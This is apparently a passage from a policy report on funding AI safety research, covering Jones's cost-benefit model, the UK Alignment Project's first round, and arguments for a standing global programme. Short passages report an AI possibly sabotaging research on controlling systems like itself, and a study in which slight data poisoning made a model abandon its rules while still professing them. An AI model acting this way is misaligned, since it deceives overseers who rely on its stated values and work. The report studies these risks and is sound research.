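Here s is the share of income to spend on reducing the risk, and δ is the probability of extinction. η is the effectiveness of spending, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and v is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Jones's cautious values are 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for v. Multiplying them gives 0.018, so spending should be about 1.8% of GDP.

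The full model replaces the fixed value of η with a curve:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

The risk starts at δ₀, and spending x can remove at most a fraction φ of it. The number α sets how fast this happens. In the baseline, the initial risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that half. The danger arrives after ten years, and future generations count for nothing. The best spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

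| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes four fifths of it | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5m | 8.3% |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

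More effective spending can lower the best amount, because a smaller budget then does most of the job.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random values, including initial risks between 0% and 2%. The average result was 8.1% of GDP, and about two thirds of the runs gave at least 1%. A third gave zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did too little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said the right number was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One percent of American GDP is over $310 billion a year, more than all private investment in American AI companies in 2025.

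These results look too high, because the calculation appears to count the cost of one year of spending but the benefit of ten. In the baseline, spending 15.8% of GDP costs about $13,400 per person each year, or $134,000 over the decade. That spending lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life, or about a quarter of the cost.

Counting all ten years of cost has the same effect on the answer as making the risk ten times smaller. Jones notes that a risk of 0.1% would justify no spending, so the corrected model justifies none at the baseline risk of 1%. At a risk of 5%, it justifies spending 8.3% of GDP, which is Jones's result for 0.5%. In a survey that Jones cites, the median AI researcher put the risk from AI at 5% or 10%, depending on the question, although the researchers were not estimating it for the next ten years alone.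 The corrected model can therefore still support enormous spending, but only for people who think the risk is well above 1%.

The corrected model gives zero at a 1% risk partly because it assumes that even the first dollars do little. That may be wrong in a small field, where the first few billion could pay for the most promising work. A simpler calculation does not need this assumption. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. Spending $7 billion a year, ten times the 2025 total, for ten years would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.002 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.998%.

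Nobody can measure an effect that small, and research that also made AI more capable could increase the risk. But the required effect is so small that a tenfold increase in funding is easy to defend, even without counting people in other countries or future generations. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without special concern for the distant future.

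Going from there to 1% of GDP is much harder to defend. The spending in Jones's model also isn't limited to research. The model was inspired by the roughly 4% of GDP that the United States gave up during the Covid-19 pandemic, mostly through reduced economic activity. The equivalent for AI might be delaying a profitable AI model, which could reduce the risk without funding any research.

### How much more money could the field use well?

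Absorptive capacity is how much more money a field can spend well, given its researchers, computing power and promising projects. A third of American private AI investment, about $95 billion, would pay for 95,000 researchers at $1 million each per year. Even if each of the 999 conference papers from 2026 had five authors who wrote no others, there would be only about 5,000 authors. Safety research could not grow that much in a year without a lot of the money going to poor work.

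The AI Safety Fund's latest round paid for eleven of more than 100 proposals. The low acceptance rate could mean that good projects are going unfunded, or that most of the proposals were weak. Funders could publish, without naming anyone, how many proposals their reviewers considered worth funding but had to reject for lack of money. That number would show fairly directly whether a larger budget would help.

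Hiring gives some evidence that the field has room to grow. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025 and said this would allow it to expand significantly, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Coefficient Giving was more cautious with its grant to Resolution, part of which depends on successful hiring. This condition is sensible because the field's capacity is uncertain. If several organisations compete for the same few experts, extra money may raise salaries without producing much more research.

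Many potential recipients of safety grants already work outside the specialist organisations. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 that *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* could examine in full, only 150 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. The search probably missed some links, but most of the field's growth seems to come from outside these groups. Grants could pay for more computing power for these researchers or free them from other work, which is quicker than training newcomers. However, some of them may study safety only occasionally, and their topics may not be the most urgent.

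Funders also need people to choose projects and check on them. Coefficient Giving expects a new grantmaker to direct over $30 million in the first year, so a tenfold increase in spending would require many more grantmakers or much larger grants. The number of grantmakers could soon matter more than the supply of money. AI wealth might add $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. If a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would receive about twice what the largest donors expect to give in 2026.

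AI could raise the limit by doing some of the research itself. A laboratory that can't find fifty more engineers may still be able to pay for AI agents that write code, run experiments and search for proofs. This works best for results that are easy to check, such as mathematical proofs. It is harder to judge whether an experiment's results will apply to future models. An AI system might also make subtle mistakes in research on how to control systems like itself, or even make them deliberately. Funders who pay for more AI-assisted research will therefore have to pay for more people and better tools to check it.

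## What have joint international funds for safety research achieved?

The Alignment Project is the main example of governments, companies and philanthropists jointly paying for AI safety research. Britain's AI Security Institute launched it on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to over £27 million and chosen its first 60 projects, and the British government promised a second round for that summer. The institute later said it was unlikely to run one in 2026.

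### Who pays for the Alignment Project?

The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists sixteen backers, but they include only three governments. Britain takes part through the institute, ARIA and the national research funder UKRI, Canada through its safety institute and CIFAR, and Australia through its own institute. Four companies (OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services) also contribute. The rest are foundations, donor funds and investors, such as Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures.

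The announcements don't break down the total by backer. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total. Canada promised C$1 million, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. That is about £550,000, or 2% of the total. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits.

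Universities, non-profits and companies anywhere in the world could apply. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and successful applicants could also get computing credits and advice from the institute's alignment researchers. The fund also offered companies venture capital, which is investment in exchange for a share of the business.

### How does the fund choose projects?

The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) describes four steps:

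1. Researchers at the institute, called research sponsors, read short proposals and judge them on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical usefulness and the team's ability to deliver. A proposal must pass on all five.
2. Each shortlisted applicant works with a sponsor for three or four weeks to improve the research plan and budget.
3. A separate panel reviews the full applications. Sponsors can't sit on it, because they might favour projects they had helped to write.
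4. A selection board makes the final decisions.

Britain controls most of this process. The UK AI Security Institute wrote the research priorities, its staff draw up the shortlist, and applications go through a British government website. But according to the institute's *How to apply*, each funder may score applications by its own criteria and set its own grant terms.

Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that Canada's contribution to the Alignment Project went to four Canadian projects, each of which receives C$165,000 a year for one or possibly two years. The total is C$660,000 for the first year, or C$1.32 million over two years if all four continue. Canada has therefore joined a British selection process while paying for research at home. The Alignment Project is thus only partly a pooled fund, but this looser arrangement probably makes it easier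 for governments to join, because ministers can point to domestic researchers who benefit.

Funders in a joint fund can also set different timetables. The institute recommended that projects it paid for directly last only four to six months, compared with 6 to 24 months for the fund as a whole. It didn't explain the difference, but a project that started in late November would have about four months before the British financial year ended. Applicants complained that the quick start left no time to recruit, and the institute replied that they could build hiring time into their plans. It normally pays grants monthly in arrears, which is also awkward for a small organisation without savings.

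### How competitive was the first round?

The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 applications, and the fund supported 60 of them, about 7.5% of all applications. The funded projects came from only 8 countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

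The 60 grants total £27 million, an average of £450,000 each. The total could include computing credits, so the average in cash may be lower. If £5 million of the total is credits, the cash average is about £370,000. The four Canadian grants are much smaller, at roughly £90,000 a year each.

The original £15 million did not cover the proposals the institute wanted to support. Irving (2025), then the institute's chief scientist, wrote in a public appeal on 27 November that about 100 applications were very promising and that the fund was £13–17 million short. New backers and further contributions then added £12 million. The institute had planned to tell applicants its decisions by 19 November, but the government did not announce the first grants until 20 February.

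Irving's appeal is unusually direct evidence that alignment research could absorb more money, because a funder had read the proposals, picked out the good ones and found that it could afford only about half of them. But he was asking for donations, which gave him a reason to rate the proposals generously, and the panel could still reject some of them later.

His numbers also don't quite match the final ones. They imply that £28–32 million would have funded about 100 projects, at around £300,000 each, but £27 million funded 60. Perhaps larger proposals were more likely to be funded, budgets grew, or part of the £27 million was not cash. The institute could clear this up by publishing each grant's value in cash and in computing credits.

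### What have the projects found?

One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, for a system called Scientist AI. One part of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero tries to reduce the risk that the checking part deceives people by training it to have as little agency as possible, meaning that it should assess claims without pursuing aims of its own. Bengio is also one of the fund's expert advisers, whose published role is to guide its direction. The institute says it considers conflicts of interest throughout the selection process, and there is no evidence that he influenced the grant. A public fund should still explain how it handled such an obvious conflict.

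Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta, one of the four Canadian grantees, is studying failures that are too rare for ordinary tests to find. Suppose a model behaves well in 10,000 independent test conversations. By a standard statistical rule, the testers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day would fail about 30,000 times a day. Jiang plans to adapt methods that statisticians use for rare events, which could help evaluators compare the safety of two models when neither fails during testing.

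The fund has also supported a published result that casts doubt on alignment midtraining, a popular method in which developers train a model on many documents about how it should behave before it practises specific tasks. They hope the model will then behave well in situations that the later training doesn't cover. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, with funding from the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving.

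Researchers trained a model to choose crews for fictional trading ships. They first midtrained it on documents about dispatchers who followed a charter of rules even when a cheaper crew was available. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

The team repeated the experiment after replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit over the charter. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. But it still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so someone who tested it only by asking about its values would have missed the change.

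In another test, the later training included demonstrations of five of the charter's seven rules. The model learned those five fully, but followed the other two only 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read about the charter. Midtraining helped, but it did not reliably replace demonstrations.

The setting was artificial, and Baines and colleagues acknowledge that leading companies may use different methods. The study is still useful work for an independent fund to support, because developers need to know when a method fails before they rely on it. One paper can't show whether £27 million was well spent, and the team might have done the study with Coefficient Giving's money alone. The default project length is a year, so most results should arrive in 2027. Grantees must submit a final report on their findings and impact, and publishing those reports would make the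 fund much easier to judge.

### Can the companies influence the fund?

OpenAI says its grant doesn't affect how the fund selects projects and only allows it to support more proposals that reviewers have already approved. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit, helps to administer the money. The timing supports OpenAI's account, since the institute had finished its shortlist months before OpenAI joined. But Anthropic and Amazon backed the fund from the beginning, and the rule that lets funders apply their own criteria also covers companies.

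The institute also depends on these companies for access to their models, which matters more than their money. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make developers share their models before release and relies on their goodwill. If OpenAI withdrew its £5.6 million, the fund would shrink by a fifth, but if it withdrew access to its models, the institute would lose much of its ability to do its main job. An official might therefore hesitate to support research that would embarrass OpenAI, even if nobody at the company asked for anything. There is no evidence that this has happened.

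Britain's financial ties to OpenAI and Anthropic have also grown. Their support for the biosecurity laboratory, which EconoTimes described, is worth up to about seven times as much as the whole Alignment Project.

### What happened to the second round?

When the government announced the 60 grants in February 2026, it said a second round would open that summer. The UK AI Security Institute also told applicants to expect this in *Our priority research areas*. On the project's main page, the institute now says it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026" but expects to offer other academic grants.

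The institute has not given a reason, so the two suggested here are guesses. It may be short of staff, because several people who ran the first round left in 2026 to start Resolution, the organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Resolution names Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from the institute among its founders and says that more of the institute's researchers will join them. The institute's alignment team had supplied much of the expertise for reading proposals and advising applicants, so losing these people would make another large round difficult. The institute may also be short of money, because the first round needed £12 million of late contributions and the institute's planned budget fell by 9% in 2026/27.

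Researchers outside the main AI safety organisations have probably lost the most. Resolution's grant is worth over four times as much as the Alignment Project, so the field has more money overall. But Resolution will mostly do its own research and doesn't currently plan to hire people who need substantial mentoring, though it may later give grants to others. The Alignment Project paid people such as the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT to apply their own field's methods to AI while staying at their universities.

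The institute's other grants may fill part of this gap. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* lists the Challenge Fund, which has a limit per project one fifth as large as the Alignment Project's, and the systemic safety programme, which chose 20 projects. In October the government promised the institute an extra £120 million, which could pay for another alignment round, but the government has not said it will.

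The other fifteen backers would have had to rebuild most of the fund to organise a second round without the institute, because the application system, the reviewers and the standard contracts were all British.

### Other ways of funding research together

Governments tried a looser arrangement in November 2024, at the first meeting of the Network of safety institutes in San Francisco. They and several foundations announced over $11 million for research on synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio and video generated or altered by AI. The contributors kept their own budgets and chose their own projects. South Korea, for example, promised $1.8 million a year for four years.

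Keeping each country's pledge separate avoids arguments over who controls the money, and one country's withdrawal need not stop the others. But it also leaves each pledge vulnerable to domestic politics. The American contribution was due to come through the aid agency USAID, which the Trump administration closed in 2025. Nobody had agreed to replace a contributor that dropped out, although adding the pledges together made them look like a single programme. Much of the research also falls outside the narrow definition of AI safety.

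Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and others have backed a $10 million call for research on multi-agent safety. This field studies what can go wrong when many AI agents interact. For example, agents that are safe on their own might spread a mistake or work together against their users' interests. Joint funding suits this subject because a single developer has little control over how its agents interact with those of other companies. The call also lets a company help choose the research topic, whereas OpenAI joined the Alignment Project after the institute had set the priorities.

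Schmidt Sciences and ARIA back both the multi-agent call and the Alignment Project, so the two funds are less independent than they seem. Their subjects also overlap. One of the Alignment Project's four Canadian grants went to Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto, who uses game theory to look for safety guarantees when several agents work together. Sharing reviewers and results could keep the two funds from paying for the same work.

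Britain and Canada have cooperated for longer, without a joint fund. They announced a partnership on the science of AI safety in May 2024 and renewed it on 13 October 2026, after changes of prime minister in both countries. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) includes regular exchanges on new AI capabilities and testing methods, work on common security standards, and possible staff exchanges and coordinated tests. The two governments also plan to share sensitive information through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand.

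The announcement includes no money for research. That makes the partnership easier to renew, because neither government has to find a new budget or agree on who should receive grants. If staff exchanges gave Canadian officials enough experience to run part of a joint fund when British staff leave, they could also help with the problem that may have stopped the Alignment Project's second round.

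## Is there a good case for a standing global safety research programme?

The Alignment Project has awarded one round of 60 grants but has no date for a second, and nobody else is obliged to continue its work. Supporters of a standing programme expect this to keep happening while safety research depends on one-off decisions by ministers and donors. They have a good case for a permanent budget to pay for shared computing power, independent testing and help for countries that have neither. The case is weaker for scientific discoveries, because one rich funder can often pay for those alone.

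### The argument in five steps

The full argument has five premises, and few people defend all of them.

1. Safety knowledge is a public good. Scientists from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, met in Venice in September 2024, and the meeting produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). (IDAIS stands for International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of such meetings.)
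2. Governments and companies therefore spend too little on it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, explain that a company bears the cost of a safety measure but captures only part of the benefit, while countries can wait for one another to pay.
3. Summits and short grants cannot correct this. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that cooperation on safety takes years or decades, while politics runs on much shorter timescales. In 2023, for example, an American order made developers of powerful models share safety details with the government, but it did not survive the change of administration.
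4. A permanent joint programme could correct it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an AI Safety Project modelled on CERN and on ITER, the international project to build an experimental fusion reactor. Leading researchers would work there with a lot of computing power and access to companies' models.
5. The benefits would exceed the costs. Jones, and Shulman and Thornley, support much more spending on preventing catastrophes, but they don't argue for a joint programme in particular.

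Safety knowledge is a public good only once someone publishes it. While a company keeps a method secret, which it can do at least for a while, the method is a club good. Many people could use it at once, but its owner decides who may. Blomquist and colleagues also point out that the computing power, money and expert staff behind the research are ordinary scarce resources. A joint programme could turn some club goods into public goods by requiring its researchers to publish. Extra spending inside companies might not have that effect.

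The label also fits only outcomes that people everywhere want. In *Why Cooperate?*, a review of a book by the economist Scott Barrett, Anomaly (2009) warns against confusing what people collectively want with what is desirable according to some moral theory. Hardly anyone wants to lose control of a powerful AI system, but countries disagree about which chatbot answers are acceptable. The public-good argument is therefore strongest for narrowly defined AI safety research.

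Some people doubt that public goods of this kind need public money. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* introduces a debate on whether basic science needs state subsidies. AI companies pay for safety research and publish some of it, so the claim can only be that they do less of it than they would if they received the full benefit. That claim has some support in particular areas. For example, the Paris Peace Forum (2026) concludes that public-interest research on how attackers could misuse AI in cyberspace gets less funding than it needs.

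To justify a joint programme, supporters have to show both that safety research is worth its cost and that the money, after administrative costs, would achieve more through the programme than through existing funders. Nobody seems to have estimated that difference.

### A worked example of free-riding

Suppose a research programme costs $100 million and would benefit ten countries by $30 million each. No country would fund it alone, because doing so would mean a loss of $70 million. Together, the ten would gain $200 million after costs. If they shared the cost equally, each would pay $10 million and have a net gain of $20 million.

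But a country that refuses to pay still gets its $30 million, as long as the others go ahead.

| Countries that pay | Cost to each payer | Net gain to each payer | Net gain to each non-payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100m | –$70m | $30m |
| 3 | $33.3m | –$3.3m | $30m |
| 4 | $25m | $5m | $30m |
| 9 | $11.1m | $18.9m | $30m |
| 10 | $10m | $20m | – |

If one country drops out, the other nine can't credibly threaten to cancel the programme, because each would still gain $18.9 million by continuing. Continuing remains worthwhile as more countries leave, as long as at least four remain. If one of the last four left, the other three would lose money by continuing and would stop, so all four have a reason to stay. Free-riding might therefore leave four countries paying for research that benefits all ten, which is unfair but still produces the research.

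In this situation, the total benefit exceeds the cost, but no single country's benefit does. Barrett, writing in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), thinks countries will probably supply such a good if they coordinate their contributions. He gives CERN and ITER as examples.

This result depends on the programme being all or nothing. Suppose instead that every extra dollar of research is worth $3 to the world, or 30 cents to each country. A country that contributes $10 million gets back only $3 million whatever the others do, so each has a reason to contribute nothing. Barrett finds that goods countries can supply in small increments are harder to provide than all-or-nothing ones. Governments may therefore find it easier to agree on a shared computing centre with a fixed price than on an open-ended grant fund.

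The example also assumes that all ten countries gain equally. If one gained $120 million and the other nine $20 million each, the total would still be $300 million, but the first country would profit even if it paid the whole bill. The United States may be in this position. The value of American lives alone could justify a tenfold increase in safety funding, even if the increase lowered the risk of extinction only very slightly. If that calculation is right, paying is in the American government's own interest, and free-riding can't fully explain why it doesn't. The argument can therefore rely less on free-riding as the benefits of safety research grow.

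The history of smallpox suggests a different explanation. According to figures Barrett cites, eradicating the disease saved the United States about $150 million a year, while all the international aid for the campaign came to $98 million over about a decade. The United States could have provided all of that aid itself and recovered the money within a year. Yet the campaign nearly failed, partly for lack of funds. Compulsory contributions approved by the World Health Assembly provided about a third of the external money, and Barrett calls the voluntary contributions "miserly".

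Governments may spend too little on safety research even when funding it by themselves would be well worth the cost. Agreeing on each government's share of the cost would help in that case too, so the unreliability of voluntary funding is a better reason for a standing programme than free-riding alone.

### Discoveries and safe use are different goods

Barrett separates public goods according to whose effort determines the result. With a "best shot" good, one successful effort is enough. For example, an American charity, the March of Dimes, funded research on both main polio vaccines, which were then used around the world. A "weakest link" good, such as eradicating a disease, depends on whoever does least, because the disease must be eliminated in every country. Other goods, such as cutting greenhouse gases, depend on the total effort.

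Blomquist and colleagues apply these categories to AI. They suggest that a breakthrough in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system meets its specification, could be a best-shot good. Basic safety monitoring wherever people develop or use AI is a weakest-link good, and common testing standards need many contributors.

Barrett's distinction leaves much less reason to fund discoveries globally. Coefficient Giving did not need nine partners to give Resolution $160 million, and if Resolution publishes a useful proof, every country can use it. There is still some reason to cooperate because, as Anomaly notes, countries that could each afford a best-shot good may prefer to let someone else pay for it. Nobody can know in advance whose attempt will succeed, either. Ten independent teams with a 10% chance each have a 65% chance of at least one success. A single rich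 funder can support ten teams, but if its reviewers all favour the same approach, the teams will probably fail together.

Safe use is different because one careless developer can endanger everyone. If nine careful developers each had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a tenth had a 10% chance, the combined risk would be about 10.8%. Halving the risk from all nine careful developers would lower it to 10.4%, while halving the tenth's would lower it to 5.9%. A programme that only published papers might help the nine without changing the tenth's behaviour.

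Reaching the tenth developer requires money for training, testing tools and technical help, and probably also a law that makes the developer use them. Such funding has a precedent in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which its members amended in 1990 to compensate developing countries for the extra cost of complying. But the Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which a research programme can't do. Research money can therefore support the task for which universal cooperation matters most, but can't complete it.

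A programme could be useful without every country joining. Only a few countries have companies that train frontier models, so most of the risk from training may depend on those few. More countries matter when people can download or steal a powerful model. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (De Neufville, 2021) summarises a review that found no single remedy for all these situations and recommended considering a mix of government regulation, markets and self-organisation.

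### Continuity and speed

A standing programme could keep researchers and tests in place for longer than a single grant can. Its staff could repeat an experiment on each new generation of models, and experts would have more reason to leave secure jobs to join it. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, a summary of a policy discussion, records a call for permanent institutions and sustained research funding in place of "ad-hoc solutions".

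An intergovernmental programme could be too slow for a field that changes every month. ITER's members signed their agreement in 2006, and the reactor is still unfinished. By contrast, Coefficient Giving decided on its grant to Resolution in six weeks.

But a programme that is slow to set up can still award grants quickly. Once governments have agreed on a budget for several years, a small panel could approve projects within weeks. A lack of money can also cause delay, and may explain why the Alignment Project announced its first grants three months late.

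Getting governments to agree in the first place is harder. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress on global governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), also from Chatham House, describes Britain's G20 presidency as an opportunity if the United States and China take part. Even governments that wait for a crisis will act faster if someone has already worked out the budget, the rules and the first projects.

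### Independence and political capture

The scientists in Venice wanted better ways to verify what developers, and perhaps other states, say about the safety of their systems. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) says "a wide range of governments and philanthropists" should fund this research to make it independent and credible. In the ten-country example, each country provides 10% of the budget, so the programme could continue after a dispute with any one of them, whereas Resolution depends on a single donor.

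If governments replaced companies as funders, political pressure could replace commercial pressure. A government that is courting AI companies may not want a programme it funds to publish embarrassing test results, and another may oppose research on surveillance. Adding members makes the programme less dependent on any one government's money but can give more governments a veto. The New Delhi declaration does not mention catastrophic risks, perhaps because 90 countries had to agree on it.

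Governments could reduce this danger by agreeing only on the budget and broad subject, and letting scientists choose the projects and publish the results. The International AI Safety Report already works similarly, since governments nominate advisers but can't veto a finding. Governments could still respond to unwelcome results by cutting the programme's budget at renewal, so commitments of five or more years would help. Companies would also keep some influence, because even a well-funded programme would need their permission to study unreleased models.

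### Computing power, access and leaks

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that countries pooled money for CERN, ITER and the International Space Station because the fixed costs were too high for universities and even for some countries. It suggests that a "CERN for AI Safety" could pool money in the same way for research on understanding and controlling AI. Universities need this kind of support, and the UK AI Security Institute advertises the Alignment Project's computing credits as a way to run experiments "beyond typical academic reach".

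Unlike a published method, a computing centre is not a public good, because one team's experiment uses time that another team could have had. The members would need rules for sharing that time, and they could exclude a country that paid nothing, so free-riding is less of a problem for the centre than for its discoveries.

Keeping powerful models and methods of attacking them in one place would also attract thieves. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) supports joint safety research but warns that such work could spread technology with both peaceful and harmful uses. It recommends careful limits on membership and strong information security. Moving a model's weights safely is extremely difficult, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

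Researchers could avoid moving the weights by running their experiments on the developers' computers under supervision. They could publish a method for detecting deception while holding back a working attack or details of a biological test. These precautions are sensible, but each one turns some of the programme's knowledge back into a club good. Countries outside the club would have to accept the programme's conclusions without seeing all the evidence.

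### Safety research that makes AI more capable

Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which work that makes AI safer can also make it more powerful. Interpretability research might help people supervise a model and also show engineers how to improve it. The same problem affects research on alignment, reliability and methods for supervising systems whose work is too difficult for people to check. A joint programme that published everything could help a careless developer catch up.

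Other safety work is easier to separate. Blomquist and colleagues list tools for monitoring and auditing, procedures for responding to incidents, shutdown mechanisms and access controls. A programme could publish this work immediately and review the rest before release.

Another $100 million of research would noticeably increase safety funding but add very little to the general effort to make AI more capable. A typical project would do little to advance capabilities, but an exceptional one could produce a new training method that spreads to every developer. Reviewers would have to judge that risk project by project, and they would sometimes get it wrong.

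### Trust and diversity

In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they also wanted countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. Without these, a country that has no frontier laboratory must trust the developer or the developer's home government. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, but a group can pay for research without them, as the four payers in the worked example show.

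Countries without frontier laboratories could also contribute to the research. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* suggests that they could act as independent evaluators and as neutral parties who check whether others are keeping an agreement. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that joint research shows participants who is working on what, so they have less reason to assume the worst. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that even competitors have some common interests in safety research.

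Medical research can neglect people who can't pay for its discoveries. Barrett cites an estimate that in 2000, the diseases affecting the world's poorest people made up 90% of the global disease burden but received 10% of research money. The National Academies' *The Role of Scientific and Technical Data and Information* (2003) mentions a World Health Organization study and a proposal to spend $1.5 billion a year, both prompted by concern about such gaps. AI safety tests in Yoruba or Swahili could be similarly neglected, because speakers of those languages are not AI companies' most profitable customers.

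Joint funding doesn't guarantee that poorer countries will trust the results. Blomquist and colleagues point out that climate agreements sometimes asked every country to share responsibility for a problem that a few had mostly caused. Poorer countries' governments may also suspect that safety requirements will slow their own development. They would have more reason to trust a programme if their scientists helped choose the projects and could repeat the tests at home.

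A global programme could also make research more uniform. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* calls attempts to consolidate international AI governance premature and considers the current variety of efforts beneficial. The same could be true of research, since one panel's mistaken idea of good science could shape the work of laboratories everywhere. But $100 million a year would be only about 5% of what the largest private donors expect to commit in 2026, and a single donor accounts for more than half of that amount. At that size, a joint programme would make funding more diverse, especially if any one of several panels could approve a project. It would threaten diversity only if governments closed their own programmes to pay for it.

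### Would it replace existing efforts?

Countries that fund a joint programme might cut their own safety research budgets. Barrett explains that when one country provides more of a shared good, others may provide less. If ten countries together put $100 million into a joint programme and cut their own safety budgets by a total of $60 million, the field would gain only $40 million and lose some national expertise.

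A joint programme could also discourage leading laboratories from doing their own safety research. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* warns of this and recommends involving the laboratories' safety researchers through advisory roles or dual appointments. Blomquist and colleagues add that calling safety a global responsibility can obscure leading developers' responsibility for their own systems. The best protection is to keep companies' legal duties separate from the programme, so that they still have to test their models whatever it does.

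Member governments could promise to maintain their national budgets, but this would be hard to check while so few of them publish comparable figures. However, most countries have little to cut. India's programme for safe and trusted AI costs about half a million dollars a year, so almost any Indian contribution to a joint programme would be new money. The risk of cuts is much greater for Britain, whose institute has a large budget and expertise that other countries already use.

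### When AI systems do the research

The Astralis Foundation expects that AI systems able to automate AI research will probably exist within a decade, and possibly much sooner. Such systems could weaken the free-rider argument. If AI cut the cost of the programme in the worked example from $100 million to $25 million, any of the ten countries would gain $5 million by paying alone. A single laboratory with the best models might also make the important discoveries before an international programme had started work.

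On the other hand, automation makes computing power more important, and public researchers have few ways to get much computing power other than pooling money. Even then they would have far less than the companies. At the rate OpenAI expected to spend on computing in 2026, $100 million would last about 18 hours, so a joint programme of that size couldn't run as many experiments as a leading developer.

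A standing programme could do more good by checking the safety research that companies' own AI systems produce. Its staff could repeat the key experiments, use another developer's models to look for errors, and have people examine the most important steps. All countries that use the technology would benefit from these checks, but the companies have a reason to keep them short.

Timing may matter more than the other considerations. If AI takes over most AI research within two or three years, a programme that needs a new treaty and a new building will probably start too late. Governments could start sooner by giving a joint budget to institutes that already have staff, computing contracts and some access to AI models.

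## What form could a global programme take, and who would pay?

Governments could give existing safety institutes a joint budget, build a central laboratory, as they did for particle physics, or put money into one fund that awards grants. A cheaper option is to have experts assess safety research without funding the research itself.

The table compares five institutions that use these designs in other fields. CERN's budget is what its member and associate countries owe for 2026, and the other budgets are rounded recent figures.

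| Institution | What it does | Who governs it | Who pays | From proposal to founding | Yearly budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Runs a central physics laboratory | A council with two delegates per member country | Members, roughly in proportion to national income | 1950 to 1954 | 1.28bn Swiss francs |
| Human Frontier Science Program | Awards grants in biology | Trustees from the member countries | Governments, with Japan paying the largest share | 1987 to 1989 | About $60m |
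| Global Fund | Awards grants against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria | Donors, recipient countries, charities and companies | Voluntary pledges, mostly from governments | 2001 to 2002 | About $4bn |
| CGIAR | Links farming research centres in several countries | A council of funders and the centres' boards | Governments, foundations and development banks | 1969 to 1971 | About $900m |
| IPCC | Assesses climate research | Member governments | Voluntary contributions from governments | 1987 to 1988 | About 10m Swiss francs |

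### How the designs have worked

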